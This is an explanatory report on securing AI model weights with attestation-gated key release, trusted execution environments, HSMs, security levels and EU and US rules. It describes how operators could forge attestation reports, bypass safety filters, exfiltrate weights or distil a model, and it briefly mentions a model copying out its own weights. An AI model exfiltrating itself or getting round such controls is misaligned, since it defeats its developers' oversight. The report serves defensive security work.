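Intel and AMD say their memory encryption isn't meant to stop someone who can attach equipment to a server. Intel doesn't plan a CVE entry for WireTap or Battering RAM, and says it has described these limits since 2021. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack of that name. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. NVIDIA also says its reference design for running proprietary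 models doesn't protect against physical attacks or side channels.

This limit is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company but fears other tenants, remote intruders or a curious administrator. A large cloud company can guard its buildings, and the TEE defends against attackers who come in over the network. AMD has sometimes gone beyond its stated limits. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needs physical access and falls outside AMD's threat model, but the company released fixes anyway.

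In our example, however, the operator is the possible thief. TEE.fail requires physical access, control of the operating system and less than $1,000, all of which a data centre operator already has. The chip makers have therefore excluded from their threat models the attacker the owner most needs protection from.

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that attestation shows a connection ends in a TEE on a genuine platform but gives no details of the machine's surroundings. Users therefore have to trust the server's location.

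The TEE still makes theft harder for an operator, because someone has to open a server and attach a device, or find a flaw like the one in Milan. This protects well against a single dishonest employee in a building where nobody may work on a server alone, but much less against a company that decides to steal the weights, because the company controls who may work on the servers.

### Which countermeasures still work after a key has leaked

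| Countermeasure | Attacker with a server of their own | Operator with an approved server | Signing key already extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved chips | Effective | Ineffective | Blocks it only if its chip isn't on the list |
| Proof of location | Effective | Weak | Same as the list |
| Certificate revocation | Only after discovery | Only after discovery | Blocks it once someone identifies the chip |
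| Minimum firmware version | Helps against old flaws | Helps against old flaws | Blocks keys of older versions if the root secret is safe |
| Guarded facility | No effect | Depends on who employs the guards | No effect |
| Stronger memory encryption | Effective on new chips | Effective on new chips | No effect while the owner accepts the old chip |

A list of approved chips works because the chip maker's certificate links each key to its chip's identity number, even if the key is stolen. A thief with a key from a server at home therefore can't sign reports for a server in the data centre. Sakurai's system lets an organisation issue a certificate for each of its chips, and the verifier compares that certificate with the attestation report. In his tests, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds. Intel offers a similar method for its processors. AMD's signing keys for cloud companies tie a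 report to a company instead, but Shen and Qin note that these keys reach the machine through a channel that depends on the chip's own key.

Sakurai excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's machines. The operator in our example has physical access to every machine on the list, so it could extract a key from one of them and forge a report that passes. The list also has to come from a source the owner trusts, or the operator could add a server from its own laboratory. The owner could record the identity numbers itself before the servers go to the data centre.

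Proof of location adds evidence about where a chip is. Sakurai describes one design that links the TEE to a TPM certified by the cloud company. Reading the TPM takes between 300 and 550 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a server that loads the weights once. But in our example, the cloud company may be the attacker. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared registry, in which independent organisations record where each chip is after checks that can include a visit. This is better evidence against a dishonest operator, though a visit doesn't show that nobody opened the server afterwards.

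Guards and cameras help most if the owner controls them. The owner could rent a locked room in the operator's building and control who enters it, or place the most valuable models only in its own data centres. Both options lose some of the convenience of using somebody else's machines, but they are the only measures in the table that can stop the operator from physically attacking the processors now in use.

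Requiring a minimum firmware version works well against ordinary flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* concerns Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious host misroutes data inside the processor to bypass SEV-SNP. AMD released fixes in late 2025 and listed the minimum versions a verifier should require, such as 28 for Genoa and 5 for Turin.

Raising the minimum version can also make an extracted key useless, because AMD's and Intel's attestation keys change with security updates. This protects the owner only briefly if the attacker still has the server and can extract the new key, and not at all if the attacker has the root seed of a Milan processor.

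Revocation is the most direct response to an extracted key, but somebody has to know which chip the key came from. Sakurai points out that an organisation can revoke its own certificates faster than a chip maker can respond.

Stronger memory encryption would remove the cause of the 2025 attacks, but it needs new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update. Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have an optional mode that checks memory integrity. According to Intel, this helps against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. It wouldn't stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic, as in WireTap and TEE.fail. Sakurai judged in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix wasn't realistic.

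An owner can also compare the number of key releases with the number of times its machines have started. If the machines have started eight times and the log shows nine releases, one release needs an explanation. But the operator controls when the machines restart, so it could claim that a server had crashed and send the forged report in place of the real one.

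## Which kinds of theft and misuse does gated key release stop?

Gated key release stops a thief who copies the stored files, and it stops most attempts by a server's administrators to read the weights from memory. It doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the release policy or take over the approved program. Misuse is a separate problem, because a user can do harm with a model without having its weights.

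### Six attackers and three setups

Suppose the owner of our trillion-parameter model is choosing between three setups. The first uses an HSM alone, so the key service sends the data key to any machine with the right login, and the model runs on an ordinary server. The second adds attestation, so the key service sends the key only to the approved program in a confidential virtual machine with confidential GPUs. The third also puts those servers in a locked room with guards employed by the owner, and nobody may work on a server alone.

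| Attacker | HSM alone | HSM with attestation | Both in a guarded facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief who copies stored files | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Administrator of the servers | Not stopped | Mostly stopped, unless they can open a server | Mostly stopped |
| Insider who can edit the release policy | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped, unless the key service is also unreachable from outside |
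| Intruder who exploits the serving software | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Supplier who alters the build | Not stopped | Stopped only if the change comes after approval | Same |
| State with access to the hardware | Not stopped | Not stopped | Slowed down |

A thief who copies the files gets 15 encrypted pieces and a wrapped data key, which are useless without the wrapping key in the HSM. Attestation still helps if the thief has also stolen a login. With an HSM alone, that login would be enough to request the data key from any computer.

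An administrator can defeat the HSM-only setup by reading the decrypted weights from the server's memory. The TEE prevents this, but an administrator who can open the server could attach one of the cheap interposers from the 2025 attacks. A rule against working alone makes such an attack much harder. The entry is still "mostly" because an administrator could exploit some flaws, like the one in AMD's Milan processors, with only remote control of the host.

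The insider with policy rights defeats all three setups, since the HSM applies whatever policy is in force and the insider can edit it from anywhere. The guarded room helps only if the key service is inside it too, with no connection to the outside. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based on interviews with more than 30 experts, identifies "break glass" accounts as a particular concern. These give a few people, for example in the legal department, emergency access to every key. An owner who counts only the key administrators could miss someone who is just as dangerous and easier to fool.

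### Why the serving software is the weak point

An intruder who exploits a bug in the serving program can run code next to the plaintext weights. Neither attestation nor the guards would detect this, because the attack arrives over the network as an ordinary request. RAND describes markets where a previously unknown flaw costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

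The best remaining defence is to limit how much data can leave. RAND advises assuming that a thief would take only 4 bits of each weight, since models still work fairly well at that precision. For our model, that is 500 GB, which a thief could copy in less than seven minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

But a server that only answers questions needs far less capacity. Asad and Grunseid measured about 2,500 tokens per second for a smaller model on eight GPUs. At roughly four bytes per token, a limit set to that rate would give:

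500 GB / (2,500 × 4 bytes per second) = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months

The limit has to be in separate hardware, where an intruder in the serving program can't change it. The limit also protects a large service less than a small one, because an intruder who took over many servers could leak a different part of the weights from each. With 100 such servers, the theft would take about six days. RAND warns that even a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities, and advises owners to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, the 100 servers could leak enough in 14 hours, but they would have to stop answering customers to do so, and somebody would probably notice.

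RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate users. The first group seems to have the better case for a service that returns only text, because a text answer is so much smaller than a terabyte file.

### Altered builds and hostile states

A program that a supplier has altered gets the key only if the supplier changed it before the owner approved it. Reproducible builds don't expose such a change if it is in a library that everyone downloads. RAND's examples include the backdoor found in 2024 in xz, a widely used compression library. Guarding the room doesn't help, because the owner's own staff install the software.

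A state can use all of these methods and also attack the hardware. RAND points out that defending against an attacker who knows 50 undisclosed software flaws is very different from defending against one who knows two. It cites an earlier estimate that half of such flaws stay hidden from outsiders for more than five years after an attacker first finds them. Guards can keep strangers away from the servers, but RAND's list of attacks also includes bribery, extortion and agents who train for years to get hired. A state can also send police into a building on its own territory.

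### Copies that encryption never reached

The table assumes that every copy of the weights is encrypted, but our model was in plaintext long before it reached the operator. The training cluster saved snapshots of it, researchers tested and adjusted it, and a backup system may have copied any of these files. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become rarer. RAND cites a 2023 news report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data.

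Research access is the hardest part to secure, because popular tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings need to read all the weights. RAND suggests three ways to let staff work with a model without being able to copy it:

- **Reviewed functions.** Staff can call only functions that the security team has checked. Even a function that returns a single weight is unsafe, because someone could call it a trillion times.
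- **Free code with limited output.** Staff can run any code on the server, but only a small amount of data can leave.
- **An isolated room.** Staff can do anything with the weights on computers that have no outside connection, and no storage device may enter or leave.

For the second method, RAND suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher and at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to take 500 GB, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only ten months. The quota therefore works well against an individual, but monitoring is also needed to catch a wider break-in.

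RAND would let at most 20 people make full copies of the weights. Some of its experts said the weights can't be secure unless only a few dozen people have access, while others said cutting access that far was neither necessary nor feasible.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a more radical option but leave its design open. The owner would train and finish the model inside a TEE and encrypt it there, so nobody, including the owner, would ever have a plaintext copy. This would probably be much harder than confidential serving, because training a large model takes far more machines.

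Encrypting the weights also doesn't protect the ideas behind the model. RAND notes that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. In a separate report, RAND extends its framework to these "algorithmic insights" and lists 44 ways to attack them.

By mid-2024, RAND knew of one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. RAND cites news reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. That count is now more than two years old, and it can't include thefts that the victims hid or didn't notice. Gated release would help against leaks that begin with someone who received the file legitimately, because that person's machine could run the model without giving them a plaintext file to share.

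### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption with at least 128-bit keys | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | 256-bit encryption, all keys in a key management system | – |
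| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, dedicated machines for weights and keys | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, no way to recover a lost key | 8 |

An HSM behind a key service meets the key-storage requirement of SL2. Attestation and a TEE add one important measure from SL4, but they don't bring our system up to SL4.

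The last column explains part of the difference. RAND counts layers as independent only if each should remain secure when all the others have failed completely. An HSM and attestation therefore count as one layer for key release, because an attacker who can forge an attestation report can get the data key even if the HSM is secure. A hardware limit on outgoing data would be a second layer, because it still works after an intruder has taken over the TEE.

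RAND presents the levels as rough guidance, not a standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed widely on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

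According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires three assurances from a TEE at SL4 and SL5:

- The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
- The TEE itself generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only code that someone has specified in advance, audited and signed.

Our system doesn't meet the first, because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on memory from the protections they claim for their TEEs. It fails the second by design, because it stores the wrapping key in an external HSM. It can meet the third with a careful review and a strict release policy.

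### A key inside the TEE or outside it

RAND's rule that the key must never leave the TEE removes some of the biggest weaknesses in our design. Under this rule, the cloud company can't use the key, nobody can intercept it on the way to the server, and a thief with a stolen administrator account has no release policy to edit.

But the owner then has to get the weights into the TEE before the key can encrypt them, either by training the model there or by copying the weights in once as plaintext. The owner also loses the HSM's tamper protection, because the key is in the memory of an ordinary server, where the 2025 attacks could reach it.

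To start a second server, the first TEE still has to check another TEE's attestation report and then release the key to it. The same happens when the owner patches the program, because the patched version has a new launch digest. Somebody has to decide which digests the old TEE will accept, and an attacker who can influence that decision can get the key. The owner could hard-code the list of accepted digests in the program, but then couldn't patch the program without bringing the weights in again.

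SL5 also rules out any way to retrieve a lost key, even though HSM owners usually want a backup. RAND accepts the inconvenience because, at SL5, it puts security far ahead of keeping the service running.

The better design depends on the likely thief. For a commercial model, an external HSM that requires several people's approval seems better, since the owner can cut off an operator and recover from a failed server. For a model that a state might steal, too many people and systems can influence an external key service. The HSM's physical protections also add little once the model is running, because the thief can attack the TEE that holds the plaintext weights.

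A single device could in principle end the conflict. RAND recommends developing devices similar to HSMs but specialised for AI, which would presumably keep the key and the weights inside the same tamper-resistant boundary. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should work on. The respondents ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, which suggests that experts regard both technologies as unfinished. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations.

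### A data centre built around the weights

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible, and it exempted models in production use from its requirement for an isolated network. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a design for running models at SL5 and claims that it can be built today with proven technology. The main elements of the design are strict partitioning, one-way links and formal methods.

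Partitioning divides the system into parts with narrow connections between them, so an intruder in one part doesn't automatically reach the others. In our example, the code that reads customers' prompts could run in a different part from the one that stores the weights.

The one-way links are data diodes, network devices that can physically carry data in only one direction. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) contrasts them with firewalls, whose rules an attacker can change by exploiting a software flaw. If no information can leave a system, its secrets are safe even if an attacker takes it over. Less trusted systems can't corrupt a system that receives nothing from them.

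A model that answers questions can't be fully closed to either incoming or outgoing data, because it has to receive prompts and send answers. Even with a separate diode for each direction, an attacker could send a malicious prompt through one and receive pieces of the weights through the other. Diodes only control which routes data can take, so the system also needs to check the data itself.

Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a design has a stated property. RAND would use them for the protocols that pass data between partitions, and would keep the components small and purpose-built to make the proofs feasible. A proof could rule out the kind of parsing bug that lets an intruder into ordinary serving software. But it covers only the stated properties, and a correct protocol doesn't stop someone from tapping a memory module.

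This approach protects against several attackers that gated release doesn't stop. If no outside machine can reach the key service, a forged attestation report from outside is useless, and so is a stolen cloud account.

RAND says that the design's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves the public and updates its software every week couldn't use it. RAND also recommends that organisations start on detailed designs and prototypes, so the claim that the centres can be built today still has to be demonstrated with a working example.

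RAND's design covers only running a trained model. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), released in May, also covers development and training. It puts all of this work on a network with no outside connection. Any system that handles the weights directly, including systems for training and research, must sit in a stricter zone called a Weight Enclave, where only tested and signed code may run. Experiments that AI models run on their own take place elsewhere on the network. These measures would protect many of the copies that gated release leaves unprotected.

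### What release rules can enforce

Preventing theft also prevents the worst kind of misuse. RAND writes that a thief with the weights has a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model, because the owner can no longer monitor or block requests. As long as the weights stay in the TEE, the owner can set conditions on their use.

The key service can require a particular customer's credentials and a chip on that customer's list before releasing the key. A company without a contract then can't start the model, even with a copy of the encrypted files. The service can't identify who types the prompts once the model is running.

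The service can enforce an expiry date by refusing all requests after it, but this stops a machine that already has the key only if the approved program regularly requests permission.

**Required safeguards.** The owner can build a filter into the approved program, such as a second model that blocks dangerous prompts. If the operator removes the filter, the key service won't release the key. The operator also can't retrain the model to ignore its safety training, as long as the approved program has no training function.

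The last condition is probably the most valuable for a model that runs on a customer's premises, where the owner has no other way to keep the safeguards in place. But the hardware has to measure the filter too. An operator who runs the filter on a separate, unattested server can bypass it and send prompts straight to the model.

### Harmful requests and bypassed safeguards

Attestation can show that a filter is present but not that it works. If a user asks for help with a cyberattack and the filter misses the request, the TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer as it would for any other user. The same happens with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the model's safeguards. The HSM and the key service are not involved in either case, because they released the key to the weights when the server started.

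A person or program must examine the prompts to catch such misuse. RAND's SL3 includes automatic and manual monitoring that combines suspicious activity across each user's sessions and across all users. This monitoring conflicts with hiding prompts from the owner and the operator. If only the TEE can read them, no employee can review a suspicious conversation, and each TEE processes only its own share of the traffic.

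The owner could have the approved program report only a warning and an account number when its filter detects something. This preserves most of the users' privacy, but they have to trust the filter not to report too much, and the owner has to judge each warning without seeing the conversation behind it.

### Training a copy from the answers

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without touching its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The new model has its own weights and behaves like the original, though usually not exactly. RAND treats distillation as a separate path that stays open even if the owner has blocked every other one. It also cites a 2024 paper by Carlini and colleagues on stealing part of a production language model, which is closer to actual theft of weights.

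Encryption can't prevent distillation, since customers must be able to read the answers they pay for. The owner can limit the number of questions per account, but a competitor asking 100 questions a day from each of 5,000 accounts would collect 15 million answers in a month, and each account would look like that of an ordinary busy customer. RAND therefore recommends looking for unusual patterns across all users as well as within each account. It also warns that an attacker with an employee's login could reset the counters that enforce the limits.

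Running the model on a customer's premises makes this harder to detect, because the customer sees every prompt and answer while the owner may see neither. The approved program could count the answers and stop at an agreed limit, but the customer could reset a counter in memory by restarting the server. The key service would therefore have to store the count and refuse to release the key again once the customer reaches the limit.

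## Who uses or requires these controls for model weights?

Companies have announced more of these controls than they have shown in daily use. Google offers its closed Gemini models on customers' premises with confidential computing, and smaller companies sell attestation-gated key release. Their announcements omit details that determine whether the weights are safe. Among official rules, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to specifying the whole arrangement, but its security measures name neither HSMs nor FIPS 140. US federal agencies must use FIPS-validated cryptographic modules for reasons unrelated to AI.

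### Closed models on machines the developer doesn't own

Few companies seem to run a closed model on their own servers. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, firms that must keep data on their premises often have to build their own models or use open ones.

Gemini is the best-known exception. Hecht announced in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* that the models would soon run on customers' premises, on Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. MediaPost's *Google Unveils AI Model That Gives Customers More* gave the third quarter of 2025 as the start of early access. A later NVIDIA post describes Gemini on Blackwell as "now in preview". Customers can try it, but a preview is weaker evidence of use than a service they already depend on.

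Most of the published promises are about protecting customer data. NVIDIA, for example, says that prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted. The promise most relevant to weights is in The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses*, which says that model owners can protect their models against unauthorised access and tampering. None of these promises specifies who holds the wrapping key, which measurements the release policy checks or whether an HSM is involved.

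Google presumably wants to control the key, because a customer who controlled it could approve a program that copies the weights. But if the customer's site has no outside connection, the key service has to be there too. The customer would then have physical possession of the HSM, which is a reason to use a Level 4 module.

OpenAI's use of Google's data centres is closer to our example. NVIDIA reports that OpenAI runs some of its most demanding workloads, including for ChatGPT, on GB200 and GB300 systems at Google Cloud. These systems pair Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace CPU, which Nertney and Mandakolathur don't list as an option for confidential mode. OpenAI therefore probably protects those weights in some other way.

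Gekker and colleagues describe joint work by Microsoft and OpenAI on Azure, and by Amazon and Anthropic on AWS, to bring confidential computing to production inference. They call the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial. The possible obstacles they list include managing keys at scale and responding to an incident when nobody can look inside the TEE. They write that in a few early cases, customers already won't buy without confidential computing.

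### Corvex's claims for its product

Corvex, which provides GPU servers, announced early availability of Secure Model Weights on 12 March (Corvex, 2026). The company claims the model's owner keeps the keys and releases one only after checking the server's hardware and software. The servers use Intel TDX with Hopper or Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, and the software builds on Confidential Containers. ML-KEM, a post-quantum method, protects the key on its way to the server.

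This is close to the design in our example, with the owner running the key service. Corvex also makes the unusual claim that the decrypted weights never appear in the server's main memory. If Corvex decrypts them on the GPU instead of in the virtual machine, the interposers from the 2025 attacks, which tap the CPU's memory, would capture less. But the announcement doesn't explain how this works. It also promises "hardware-encrypted GPU memory", whereas *CloakLM* describes the weights in GPU memory as plaintext.

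Seth Demsey, Corvex's co-chief executive, overstates the protection when he calls it "a certainty". Chuang and colleagues forged TDX reports on fully updated machines, and Corvex, as the operator, has the physical access their attack requires.

The announcement does not name a customer, HSM or FIPS level. An owner who wants to keep the wrapping key in a certified HSM would have to ask whether the product supports one. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, which addresses the same problem, is also at an early stage.

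### What the largest developers have said

In 2024, OpenAI called for extending trusted computing from ordinary processors to AI accelerators such as GPUs, so that weights could stay encrypted until they reached a chip whose identity had been verified. Hardware has since moved in that direction, most clearly with Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs.

Gekker and colleagues cite OpenAI's call and publications from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and conclude that leading developers independently identified confidential computing as essential for their most capable models. That seems a fair description of what these companies think, but the companies commit to very different things in these publications.

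Anthropic's contribution is the design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which isn't evidence that Anthropic serves Claude this way.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework goes further, according to Gekker and colleagues, and specifies confidential computing capabilities for the highest-risk models. They cite version 1.0, which Google DeepMind has since revised, so this specification may have changed.

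Gekker and colleagues also write that developers' safety policies require stronger controls, "possibly including confidential computing", for models at ASL-4 and above. ASL-4 is one of the higher tiers in Anthropic's scale of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. Such a commitment applies only once the developer judges that a model has reached the tier.

Microsoft's guides to secure key release are for its cloud customers. They are good evidence that Microsoft sells the necessary tools, but not that it uses them to protect its own models.

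### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet them, and an appendix to its security chapter lists measures for "unreleased model parameters". These measures apply until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so they also cover closed models that customers can already use.

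| Where the weights are at risk | Measure in the Code | What it would mean in our example |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten copies | A registry of every device and location that stores the weights | The owner would also list the training cluster and backups |
| Storage and transport | Encryption with "at least 256-bit security", keys on a TPM | The 256-bit AES data key is strong enough, but the wrapping key is in an HSM |
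| Temporary storage | Decryption only into non-persistent memory | The approved program must not write plaintext weights to a disk |
| Use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" | A confidential virtual machine and confidential GPUs |
| Physical access | Only required staff, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices | Someone would have to look for interposers |

For weights in use, the relevant wording in the appendix is "implementing confidential computing as appropriate, using hardware-based, and attested trusted execution environments". This covers the TEE and attestation, but the appendix doesn't state that a key service must check the attestation report before releasing the key. A developer could follow the wording and still have a weak release policy.

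For stored weights, the European Commission asks for "encryption keys stored securely on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)". That is an odd choice for a model like ours, because a TPM belongs to one machine, which in our example belongs to the operator. An HSM controlled by the model's owner would be better.

The Code lets a developer replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, according to the online copy of its *Safety & Security Chapter* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The developer must justify the change in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which should be easy to do for an HSM.

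The 256-bit requirement could be harder to meet than it looks, because the data key is only as safe as the encryption around it. A 2,048-bit RSA wrapping key gives about 112 bits of security. Even Kyber-768, the version of ML-KEM that Corvex uses, is roughly comparable to 192-bit AES. On a strict reading, neither would meet the requirement if an attacker could record the wrapped data key along with the encrypted weights. A 256-bit AES wrapping key avoids this problem in storage, and the largest version of ML-KEM does so in transit to the TEE.

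### How far the Code binds a developer

The Code is voluntary. A developer can show compliance with the AI Act by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but can't opt out of the Act itself. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The Act presumes that a model falls under the strictest duties if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. If our model uses all its parameters for every token, it reaches the threshold after:

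10^25 / (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 trillion tokens

Leading developers train on many times that amount, so our owner would almost certainly be covered. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and warned that the threshold might soon apply to hundreds of models.

The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with openly downloadable weights, which matters a great deal for older models. The exemption makes sense for public safety, because a thief would gain nothing more dangerous than what anyone can download, but it doesn't protect the owner's commercial interest in keeping the model secret.

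The developer also decides which attackers its security must stop, but they must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others it expects. The duty to consider insiders makes it difficult to argue that TEEs aren't "appropriate" for the developer's goal, since TEEs are meant to stop insiders such as server administrators.

If someone steals the weights, or the model copies its own weights out, a developer that has signed the Code must report the breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved.

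### American state laws and government advice

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", as summarized by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law is binding, but it doesn't prescribe a technology, and this clause doesn't mention encryption, TEEs, HSMs or FIPS 140. The requirement to publish a framework applies to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025).

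According to an analysis by the California Legislature, these developers must "write, implement, and comply with" the framework. If a developer writes that it releases keys only to attested machines, it is legally required to do so. This could make cautious lawyers prefer vague wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers can redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity, so outsiders may not learn the details anyway.

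California's reporting duty is narrower than the EU's. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) counts unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief who copied our model and sold it to a competitor wouldn't trigger that clause.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to meet safety and security duties, and lawmakers revised the final version to follow California's SB 53 closely. A developer that complies with SB 53 should have little extra work on weight security, though it would still need to check the New York wording.

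In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies issued guidance advising organisations to encrypt stored model weights and keep the encryption keys in an HSM. The guidance also suggests an HSM as one possible place for the weights themselves, which wouldn't work for a model as large as ours. The guidance doesn't bind private companies.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, although the government wants to turn it into an international standard. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) summarises the code's rule for developers as "proportionate protection" for confidential weights. Depending on the model, a developer could meet this rule with anything from a well-managed password system to TEEs in a guarded room.

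### When FIPS validation is compulsory

A US federal agency must use FIPS-validated cryptography when it encrypts sensitive but unclassified information. This rule is much older than today's AI models and covers all such information, including tax records and email. Cloud companies that want federal customers meet it through FedRAMP.

When an agency sends prompts to our trillion-parameter model, the service must protect the agency's prompts and answers with validated cryptography. This rule doesn't automatically cover the key that protects the weights, because the weights belong to the developer. If the agency fine-tunes the model on its own sensitive records, the new weights may contain some of that information, and the agency would have good reason to treat them as sensitive too.

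Even then, a validated Level 1 software library may be enough, because the agency chooses a level that suits the application. A private customer can also demand a Level 3 HSM in its contract, which would be a stricter requirement for the developer than any of the AI rules above.

### How experts ranked confidential computing

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues published an agenda for the whole field of AI security that ranked confidential computing fourth in importance. They invited 30 experts to be interviewed, interviewed five, and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take.

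The researchers converted scores of 1 to 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Confidential computing averaged 42.73, compared with 46.89 for the top project, a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The 42.73 average and its reported spread fit eleven scores, four 5s and seven 4s. With those scores, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would have moved confidential computing to first place, and one changing a 5 to a 4 would have moved it to ninth.

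The exact rank therefore means little, but the agreement among scorers is more informative. Scores for confidential computing varied less than those for any other project in the detailed results, and apparently everyone who scored it thought it was important.

It also had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects in those results, at 0.02. The researchers calculated this as:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

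The formula gives lower scores to work that is difficult or that many others are already doing, and confidential computing is probably both. The highest-scoring project, at 2.29, was an online collection of security resources, which had an importance of only 8.75. A low score is a reason for a newcomer with a small budget to choose another project, but not for the owner of valuable weights to skip the TEE, because the formula doesn't measure how well a finished system protects them.

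The tamper-proof weight module, ranked eighth in importance, scored almost as badly on cost-effectiveness, at 0.03. Its designers would need to go beyond FIPS 140-3, which Gekker and colleagues describe as a foundation that wasn't explicitly designed to address state attackers. They cite estimates that developing tamper resistance against such attackers would take 18 months to four years. The module would also need an interface that limits how much its outputs reveal about the weights. HSM designers could draw on decades of cryptographic research for the equivalent problem, but AI inference has no comparable research yet.
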